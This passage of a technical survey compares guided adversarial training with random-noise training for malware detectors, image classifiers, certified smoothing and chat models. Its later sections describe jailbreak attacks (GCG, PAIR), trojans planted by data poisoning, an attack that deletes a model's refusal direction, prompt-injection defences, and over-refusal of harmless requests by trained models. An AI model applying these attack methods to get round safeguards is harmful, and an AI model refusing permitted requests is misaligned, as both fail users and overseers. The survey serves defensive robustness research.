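| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to where the examples lie. In the botnet task, both kinds of example moved in nearly the same direction, and the feature both changed most was the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the text tasks, the directions were also similar, but the synonym examples covered a wider range. In the malware task, the directions and distances differed much more. AIMED moved a file 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified benign file, while PGD moved it 0.02 times that distance.

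The PGD examples may also have failed to help because they were not guided by the malware detector being trained. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no useful gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the examples on a separate neural network. However, examples from another search method, which followed some of the rules for valid files, did not help either.

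Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, more computation won't change that. Their evidence is that raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. At the speeds they report, 6,000 PGD examples take 12 seconds to make and 1,500 AIMED examples take 19 hours, so the two methods were not compared at anything close to equal computation. Still, the lack of improvement gives little reason to expect much from more examples of the same kind.

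GreedyBlock fits their explanation fairly well. Its files are as unrealistic as PGD's feature lists, but like Disp and Kreuk files, they contain large blocks of misleading bytes. The search also uses the current detector. Greedy's scattered changes resemble those attacks less, and training on them gave less protection. The explanation is plausible, but Lucas and colleagues did not measure the directions or distances of their training examples.

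### How the features and the model affect training

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) found that realistic examples don't always train better detectors. The study used two feature sets to describe Android apps. DREBIN is a very long list of features, most of them absent from any one app, while RAMDA is a much shorter and denser list.

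Bostani and colleagues trained with two unrealistic gradient attacks, PGD and JSMA, and two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid uses none of its internal details. The table shows how much robust accuracy deep networks gained from this training. The researchers calculated the gain by subtracting the robustness that an ordinary detector has only because the attack can make a limited number of changes.

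| Training examples | DREBIN, PK-Greedy attack | DREBIN, EvadeDroid attack | RAMDA, PK-Greedy attack | RAMDA, EvadeDroid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.6% | 27.9% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.6% | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.5% | 71.0% | 31.6% |
| EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% | 94.3% | 85.5% |

Training examples were limited to 50 feature changes, except for EvadeDroid examples on DREBIN (80) and PK-Greedy examples on RAMDA (90). Training DREBIN on realistic PK-Greedy examples protected it almost only against PK-Greedy, while training it on unrealistic JSMA examples protected it against both attacks. For RAMDA, training on EvadeDroid examples gave the best protection against both.

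Bostani and colleagues suggest that blind exploration works better than gradients when there are few features, because gradients may keep leading to the same weaknesses. This resembles the argument for random search over rotations. However, their experiment compared kinds of search and included no training on purely random changes, so it can't show that an unguided method would do as well as EvadeDroid.

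Stronger attacks did not reliably make better training examples either. Detectors usually get PGD's examples wrong with higher confidence than JSMA's, yet 137 of 240 JSMA-trained detectors were more robust than their PGD-trained counterparts. Bostani and colleagues found that a better clue was whether the training examples altered the same features as the later attack. Training tended to help more when they did, which agrees with the botnet result of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

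The loss in ordinary detection depended on the type of model. On DREBIN, PGD training lowered a linear classifier's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 86.1% to 72.6%, while PK-Greedy training lowered it only to 85.1%. Neither method lowered the scores of deep networks by much. A linear classifier has few ways to fit an impossible example without misclassifying real ones. However, Greedy training still lowered detection by ten points for MalConv, which is a deep network.

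### Validity and computation in 2026

Newer research still involves a choice between quick feature changes and slow working programs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trains detectors that adapt as malware changes over time, using either kind of example. It computes new PGD changes to the features for every batch, but generates the working programs in advance by running the MalGuise attack against the undefended detector. Those programs are valid examples, but they don't adapt as training changes the detector's weaknesses.

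Some comparisons still leave out adversarial training because it takes so much computation. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) left it out of *EXE-Bench*, which ranks 30 Windows malware detectors. They say that the fastest published method took 5.7 days to train for three epochs on a training set half the size of theirs, and that the code for the training attacks is unreleased or incomplete.

Ponte and colleagues' most robust detector used decision trees and features designed by experts, with no adversarial training. It scored 0.80 on a robustness scale from 0 to 1, while MalConv scored 0.18. Once the features are ready, the detector trains in four minutes. They tested it with gradient-free attacks that overwrite part of a file's header or insert new content, but not with IPR or Disp, so its score is not comparable with GreedyBlock's 0.83.

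## What training on random noise does achieve

Training an image classifier on random noise gives it almost no protection against an attacker who follows the gradient. It helps more when rain, blur or a poor camera alters the image, because no attacker is then searching for the worst possible change. Noise can also stabilise one-step adversarial training, and training on it is the basis of the most scalable way to prove that no small change can alter a classifier's answer.

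### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculated how close the nearest adversarial example should be, given how often a classifier fails under random noise. They used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, the Euclidean distance from the image to the nearest error is

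```
distance  =  −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)
```

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. With σ = 0.1 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, which is 24 times the length of the shortest change that causes an error.

Ford and colleagues then tested deep networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The PGD-trained network departed from the prediction the most, with errors farther away than expected from its performance in noise.

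The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a related result that holds for any classifier, limits the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error to at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the fraction of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong. For that median distance to reach 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the classifier can fail on at most about 3 noisy copies in ten million. Noise training falls far short of that accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with σ = 0.15 got 99.9% of noisy training images right, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

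Measuring accuracy in noise is also a quick way to check for gradient masking. Several published ImageNet defences already known to mask gradients did no better in noise than an ordinary network. But the check can give false alarms. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained digit network resists small pixel changes, yet it scored 78.2% in strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

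### Blur, noise and weather

The CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C benchmarks measure accuracy on images with common corruptions such as blur, fog, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity. The table gives some of Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results. For the noise-trained network, the noise level was chosen at random between 0 and 0.1 for each training image. The average leaves out Gaussian noise.

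| Training | Average | Speckle noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| PGD | 80.9% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.2% | 91.1% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Noise training matched PGD training on average, although a seven-step PGD update takes about eight times as much computation. Noise training did better on noise, while PGD training did better on every kind of blur. Both did much worse than ordinary training on fog and low contrast. A likely reason is that these corruptions shrink the differences between pixels, and both kinds of training teach a network to ignore small differences. Training with noise levels of up to 0.4 reduced average accuracy to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

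In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found larger benefits on ImageNet-C after carefully tuning the noise. They started from a trained ResNet-50, added noise to half of each batch, and found that a single noise level of σ = 0.5 worked best.

They also tested a form of guidance that chooses the distribution of the noise instead of the change to each image. A small generator network turns random numbers into noise and is trained to maximise the classifier's average loss for noise of a fixed total size. In the basic version, the generator treats every pixel independently, so it can't produce a pattern aimed at a particular image. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier.

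Learned noise was a much stronger attack than Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise needed a length of 39.0 to fool the original network on a typical image, while learned noise needed only 16.2. The network trained on learned noise withstood learned noise of length 95.4, compared with 31.8 for the network trained on Gaussian noise.

The gain on real corruptions was much smaller. The last column of the next table leaves out the benchmark's noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise.

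| Training of ResNet-50 | Natural accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Guided pixel changes | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, no replay | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus restyled images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

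Learning the noise distribution added only 0.6 points on corruptions other than noise. That gain depended on replay, which mixes in noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier does not forget it. Without replay, learned noise did slightly worse than plain Gaussian noise. AugMix, which combines random image edits without using the model, nearly matched the best guided combination in the last column. For corruptions not chosen adversarially, variety in the training changes seems to matter more than guidance.

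The network in the second row, which Shafahi and colleagues trained adversarially, did worse on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one, whereas PGD training had helped on CIFAR-10-C. Much of the difference comes from the adversarially trained network's natural accuracy, which was 16 points lower. The two networks' relative losses on corrupted images were similar, as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 48% of its natural accuracy and the ordinary one kept 52%.

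The ranking reverses when an attacker chooses the change. Rusak and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, and measured robust accuracies of 18.1% for ordinary training, 28.1% for training on Gaussian noise, 28.6% for training on learned noise and 58.5% for training on guided pixel changes.

### A guarantee from noisy votes

The link between noise errors and distance can also yield a proof of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a "smoothed" one. For an image x, the smoothed classifier outputs the label that the base classifier gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise added.

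Suppose the base classifier gives label A with probability p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

```
R  =  (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
```

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a base classifier that answers A on most of the old cloud must also answer A on part of the new one. The worst possible base classifier puts all its other answers where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and label A's share of the vote after the change is

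```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )
```

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. This radius is also the distance Ford and colleagues derived for a linear classifier, with μ = 1 − p_A. The proof holds for any network and any method of attack, and no larger radius can be proved without more information about the base classifier.

For a deep network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

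```
draw 100 noisy copies of x;  A = the most common answer
draw 100,000 more copies and count the votes for A
p = a lower bound on A's true share, with 99.9% confidence
if p > 1/2:  return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
otherwise:   return no answer
```

For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive label A. The lower bound p is then about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29 and the radius is 0.57. This radius covers changing 1,000 pixel values by four brightness steps each, or one value by 145 steps. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ, so certifying large changes requires more noise. But more noise hides more of the picture, and natural accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

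Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Classifying an image without certifying the result needs far fewer copies of it, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies.

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary classifier rarely recognises heavily noisy images, so its radii would be small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ. Random noise suits this purpose because the base classifier only has to label noisy images.

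### Adding guidance to the smoothed classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tested whether guidance improves on this noise-only training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier and then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the result:

```
draw m noise samples n1, ..., nm
x̂ = x
repeat T times:
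    p = average probability of the correct label over x̂ + n1, ..., x̂ + nm
    move x̂ to increase −log(p), staying within distance ε of x
update θ on (x̂ + n1, y), ..., (x̂ + nm, y)
```

The attack averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the losses instead would favour changes that make the base classifier extremely wrong on a few copies. Suppose one change gives the correct label a probability of 99% on half the copies and 0.01% on the other half, while another gives it 30% on all of them. The first has the higher average loss, 4.6 against 1.2, but the second lowers the average probability further, to 30% instead of 49.5%.

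Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, it is a lower bound on robustness, apart from the small chance that the estimate is wrong.

| Dataset and radius | Noise only | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
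| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 43% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 29% | 37% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 20% |

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of guidance, because Salman and colleagues chose the best SmoothAdv network at each radius from a grid of up to 640 settings on CIFAR-10, while the noise-only column comes from four networks. It is fairer to compare single networks trained with the same σ, here 0.25. Noise-only training gave 75% natural accuracy and 43% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. SmoothAdv with two PGD steps and one noise sample gave 77% and 49%. With six steps of DDN, an attack that searches for the nearest misclassified input, it gave 76% and 54%. Guidance helped without lowering natural accuracy in these runs, although settings aimed at larger radii did lower it.

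Each SmoothAdv update with T steps and m samples needs m(T + 1) forward-backward pairs per image, compared with one for noise-only training. That is 3 for the two-step run, 7 for the six-step run and 88 for the most compute-intensive setting, which uses ten steps and eight samples. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv training took up to six days, compared with two for noise alone.

Salman and colleagues did not give noise-only training the same amount of computation. More computation probably would not have closed the gap, because Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network already classified nearly all its noisy training images correctly and failed mainly on new ones. The extra computation also matters less here than in ordinary adversarial training, because certifying a single image takes 100,000 forward passes.

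Salman and colleagues tested whether any guided training would be enough by running two controls with ordinary PGD. One trained on PGD examples of the base classifier, and the other added noise to those examples before training. SmoothAdv achieved noticeably higher certified accuracy than either. All three methods used two attack steps and one noise sample, so there was nothing to average. SmoothAdv's advantage over the second control must therefore come from computing the gradient on the noisy image, the kind the base classifier will have to classify, instead of on the clean one.

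These guarantees are still weak for changes as large as those pixel attacks make. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74. At radius 1.75, certified accuracy was 10% with noise alone and 24% with SmoothAdv, far below the 75.3% that the leading adversarially trained network scores under AutoAttack. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because a Euclidean radius of 1.75 also includes many changes that exceed 8/255 in some values.

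### Denoising before classification

Newer methods rely mainly on a denoiser, a network that removes the noise from each copy before the classifier labels it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing classifier with an existing diffusion model, an image generator that learns by predicting the original image from a randomly noisy version. They trained neither any further. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

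On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, compared with 56% for SmoothAdv. At radius 3, it reached only 13.1%, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv. Some of the gain at small radii comes from the size of the models, with 552 million parameters in the denoiser and 305 million in the classifier. Carlini and colleagues also benefited from additional training data. Still, the result shows that unguided noise can yield high certified accuracy at small radii, since the diffusion model's training involves no search for damaging changes.

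They denoised each copy in a single step. *DensePure* (2022) instead used more denoising steps and a vote over several denoised versions, which raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 59.8% to 67.0% on its test images with σ = 0.5. The extra computation slows certification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which builds on the same diffusion model and type of classifier, found that additional steps also add randomness that lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

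Guidance still helps after denoising. The denoiser makes mistakes, so the classifier receives slightly distorted pictures. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the classifier on these pictures. For guided training, they drew random noise, changed it by one gradient step to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained on the denoised pictures. The table compares ImageNet certified accuracy after this training and after fine-tuning on purely random noise.

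| Fine-tuning | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Guided noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Training on random noise gave about half of the total gain at radius 0.5 and most of it at radius 2. The test used only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image and the smaller differences could be chance. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, guidance raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.0% to 62.8%, but made no difference at radius 0.25.

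The guided step has to send a gradient back through the denoiser, which in this experiment has about six times as many parameters as the classifier. If computation is proportional to parameter count, a guided update takes roughly two and a half times as much computation as a random one. More gradient steps added little on MNIST, where Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 92.8% of images at radius 1 with one step and 93.0% with two or four.

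### Noise at test time without a certificate

Some defences add noise at test time but take no vote, so they offer no guarantee. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 47.0% under AutoAttack. Adding noise to its inputs lowered this to 39.0%, because the network had not learned to handle noise. They then froze the network, inserted small units and trained only those units on guided examples with noise. Robust accuracy rose to 70.0%, and smoothing the noisy image with a filter raised it to 76.1%.

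This result may overstate the network's robustness. After the training, the input gradients for different noise draws were nearly at right angles, so an attacker has to average many of them to find a useful direction. Without the filter, accuracy fell as the attacks averaged over more draws. When Ye and colleagues removed the noise at test time, the unfiltered network scored 37.4%, which was lower than before they added the new units. This suggests that much of the gain came from making the gradient hard to estimate.

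## Guided perturbations in language models

Guided search is difficult on text for the same reason as on the bytes of a program. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an embedding, as MalConv does with bytes. A gradient step on the embeddings almost never lands on the embedding of a real token, so a guided search over text has to try out whole tokens, which is slow. It takes less computation to perturb the embeddings, or the activations inside the network, and never turn the result back into text.

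### Searching text and perturbing embeddings

Developers usually fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker tries to reword or extend a request so that the model complies. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a common attack, adds extra tokens to the request. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for those tokens, then runs the model on each candidate to see which makes it most likely to comply. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the target model's replies, so it needs no gradient.

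R2D2 is a form of adversarial training that uses GCG to find its examples. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, ran PGD on the embeddings instead:

```
take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ
repeat 10 times:
    move the embeddings of x to make ŷ more likely,
        keeping each token's change within a set length
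update θ to make y more likely and ŷ less likely on the moved embeddings
```

One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. Another, CAPO, uses no such conversations, and its loss penalises large changes from the model's original behaviour.

| Cost | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to make one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes for the whole training run | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
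| Seconds per weight update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

CAPO needed about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2 in total, partly because it trained on fewer examples. An R2D2 update covers 32 attacked requests and a CAT update covers eight, so the time per attacked request differs by a factor of about 120.

Pass counts can exaggerate the reduction in GPU time, because GCG can test many candidates in parallel. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbed both the embeddings and the activations at four layers. This method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

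Perturbed embeddings are invalid training examples, like GreedyBlock's broken programs, so robustness to them might not carry over to real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect that it does. For a simplified type of transformer, it proves an upper bound on the error under text attacks that falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, although their reported p-value implies that the correlation is based on only four models.

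### Attack success and refusals

The next table compares three versions of Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", have the same grammatical form as the harmful ones.

| Measure | Original | Embedding PGD | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR success | 87.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 99% | 42.5% |
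| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.3% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.28 | 5.51 | 5.74 |

R2D2 did slightly better than the embedding-trained model against the attack used in R2D2's training, but much worse against PAIR. It also refused most of the harmless requests, though it would tell a story when asked politely. This over-refusal did not show up in MMLU scores because the benchmark is usually run without the formatting that marks a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, the embedding-trained model refused 217, and the original model refused none. Embedding-based training, which requires less compute, therefore causes over-refusal too.

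Results varied between models. On Phi-3-Mini, a smaller chat model, CAPO stopped every GCG and PAIR attack, and the model still answered 90% of harmless requests. CAT left PAIR's success rate on the same model unchanged at 40%, and the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests. Each attack success rate is based on 40 requests, so one request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The Zephyr comparison isn't well controlled, because R2D2 started from a different version of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues applied both methods to the same Llama-2 chat model. PAIR succeeded 6.5% of the time after R2D2 and 3.0% after embedding training, while GCG succeeded 0.7% and 1.9% of the time, respectively. Both trained models complied with about 94% of benign requests. Embedding perturbations therefore seem to give roughly the same robustness as searched text, with much less computation.

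Extending the perturbations to the inner layers also made Llama-3-8B harder to attack. Compared with ordinary refusal training, PAIR's success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The model still complied with 99.8% of benign requests, but its MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

One gradient step may be enough. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one-step CAPO lowered GCG's success on Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps. The one-step model lost slightly more general ability. They tested it only against GCG, so the result is weak evidence that it avoids the collapse seen in image classifiers.

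Fine-tuning with no perturbation changed GCG's success by at most 2.5 points, so the perturbations matter. But neither Xhonneux and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues, in their jailbreak experiments, trained a model on random perturbations of the same size, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from following the gradient.

### Random perturbations of the same size

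Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, did include that control. They fine-tuned models in three ways: with random perturbations of a hidden layer, with PGD perturbations of the same layer (which they call latent adversarial training), and with PGD perturbations of the input (for text, the embeddings).

If a score is linear in a hidden layer's activations, a guided perturbation should also move it much further than a random one of the same size. For an activation with 4,096 entries and a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the guided shift in the score is 64 times the standard deviation of the random shift.

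Before this fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in each model by poisoning its training data. A trojan is a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as a small patch in a photograph. None of the fine-tuning used the triggers. The researchers then tested whether the trojans survived and how well the models resisted types of attack absent from training.

On images, guided perturbations worked better than random ones. Casper and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with many perturbation sizes and plotted natural accuracy against robustness to 18 new attacks. Latent adversarial training produced all of the best trade-offs, both for these attacks and for two kinds of trojan. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than pixel PGD did for the new attacks, 68% more for patch trojans and 1.5% more for trojans with natural triggers. The researchers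 give no such percentages for random perturbations, which appear only in their plots, so the experiment doesn't establish how large the advantage of guidance was.

The advantage was much less clear for text. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, guided latent perturbations gave the most balanced trade-offs but did not always beat random ones. Their gain over embedding PGD was only about 1%. In Llama-2-7B, which guided method removed trojans better depended on the dataset, and all three kinds of training sometimes made a trojan more persistent.

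These experiments don't settle the matter for chat models. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they did not give the random arm extra training to match PGD's computation. Trojans are also a hard test for any of these methods, since nothing in the fine-tuning data indicates what the trigger is.

### Unguided rewording

Other studies have compared guided training with unguided changes to the text itself. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive (*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, 2022). One unguided method, back-translation, translates a review into another language and back. Another, SSMBA, generates variants with a separate language model. The guided text method in the table uses the gradient to choose which words to replace, and was the most robust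 of three such methods on the longer IMDB reviews. Attack success is averaged over four word-replacement attacks.

| Training | Minutes, IMDB | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 85.3% |
| SSMBA | 113 | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| Back-translation | 211 | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 85.0% |
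| Guided word replacement | 1,494 | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 83.9% |
| PGD on embeddings | 158 | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

Back-translation beat guided word replacement on IMDB in a seventh of the time, and roughly matched it on MR, a set of shorter reviews. The two methods draw on different perturbation sets, since back-translation rewrites whole sentences and guided replacement changes individual words. The result therefore shows that a good perturbation set can matter more than guidance, but not that random choice beats guided choice within one set.

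PGD on embeddings worked well for Xhonneux and colleagues but gave no consistent protection in the experiments by Altinisik and colleagues, who used three steps and very small perturbations. These perturbations may have been too weak to imitate replacing a word.

Unguided paraphrasing also did about as well as guided training in *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025), which sought to make models answer equally well however a user phrases a question. The study tested each model on 100 questions with ten paraphrases each and scored its worst answer to each question against GPT-4's. For Llama-3-8B, the worst answer's average chance of winning was 1.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.8% after adding 10,000 paraphrases to the training data and 2.0% after latent adversarial training, the guided method. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.0%, 1.6% and 1.4%. With so few questions, the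 differences between paraphrasing and latent adversarial training are too small to rank the two. This study did not test random latent noise either.

### Random noise and ordinary accuracy

Researchers had perturbed embeddings for another purpose before jailbreaks became a concern. Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset can make it overfit, and two guided methods, SMART and FreeLB, reduced this by training on embeddings that gradient steps had moved. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the gradient search with plain noise:

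```
loss  =  L(θ, x, y)  +  λ · (difference between the outputs on x and on x + z)
z     =  normal or uniform random noise added to the embeddings
```

SMART uses almost the same loss but searches for the z that makes the difference largest. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, the noise method takes four, and SMART or FreeLB takes at least six.

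| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Duplicate questions (QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 68.0 | 92.2 |
| FreeLB | 96.7 | 71.1 | 92.6 |
| SMART | 96.9 | 70.6 | 92.4 |
| Random noise | 97.0 | 71.2 | 92.4 |

Noise matched or beat guided perturbations on most tasks. The noise scores are the best of ten runs, and the FreeLB and SMART scores come from earlier papers, so differences of a few tenths mean little. Noise also needs less computation, which is reason enough to prefer it for this purpose, and *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) later used it as a baseline in place of FreeLB and SMART.

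This finding doesn't conflict with the results on robustness, because Aghajanyan and colleagues did not attack their models. Accuracy on new text is an average over sentences that were not chosen to fool the model. The mild penalty that Bishop derived for steep slopes can raise that average by discouraging overfitting, but an attacker needs only one direction that is still steep.

In the BERT experiments, PGD on embeddings gave the highest accuracy on both sets of reviews, but on IMDB it made the attacks more successful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that penalising a model's sensitivity to small perturbations usually takes less computation than adversarial training, but can protect the model less against targeted attacks.

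### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Latent adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) reports an attack on Llama-2-7B that deletes the direction in its activations that most separates harmful from harmless requests. After the attack, the original model refused 20.4% of harmful requests, an embedding-trained version refused 38.1%, and a latent-trained version refused 16.9%. Latent training had concentrated the difference between the two kinds of request in fewer directions, which made it easier to delete. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so it mainly threatens models with public weights.

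*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random latent noise as a defence in its own right. It adds perturbations of a fixed size to selected hidden layers, trains for just 20 steps and then blends the new weights with the old. The paper's safety benchmark perturbs activations directly, which someone who can only send text to a model cannot do.

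Most of the newer work uses guided perturbations and tries to reduce the compute required or target the perturbations better. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids updating all the model's weights, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives harder examples more influence on each update. MixAT, a method from 2025, adds some text attacks to embedding training. The MixAT paper reports that it takes about as long to run as CAT or CAPO.

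Training on adversarial text found by search has returned as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. Meta-SecAlign, the leading earlier defence built into a model's weights, trains the model on examples from a fixed template that pastes an unrelated instruction into the data. The trained model resists such templates well but fails more than 95% of the time against the strongest attacks that adapt to it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) instead uses PAIR during training to search for injections that fool the current model, with up to 240 attempts per example.

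Switching from the template to searched injections cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack. A new loss function cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. With both changes, an attacker allowed 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability.

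The template runs used far less computation, but more of them would probably not have closed the gap, because the model already handled the template well. Chen and colleagues have released the injections their search found, so other developers can train on them without repeating the search.

Guided and unguided text edits can also work together. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or grade chatbot answers. They trained these models on simple character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps, one-step embedding PGD and inserted sentences. Each method often failed to protect against other kinds of attack. Combining all four could make models more robust than any single method did, even against the attack that method targeted, and it also improved ordinary ranking.
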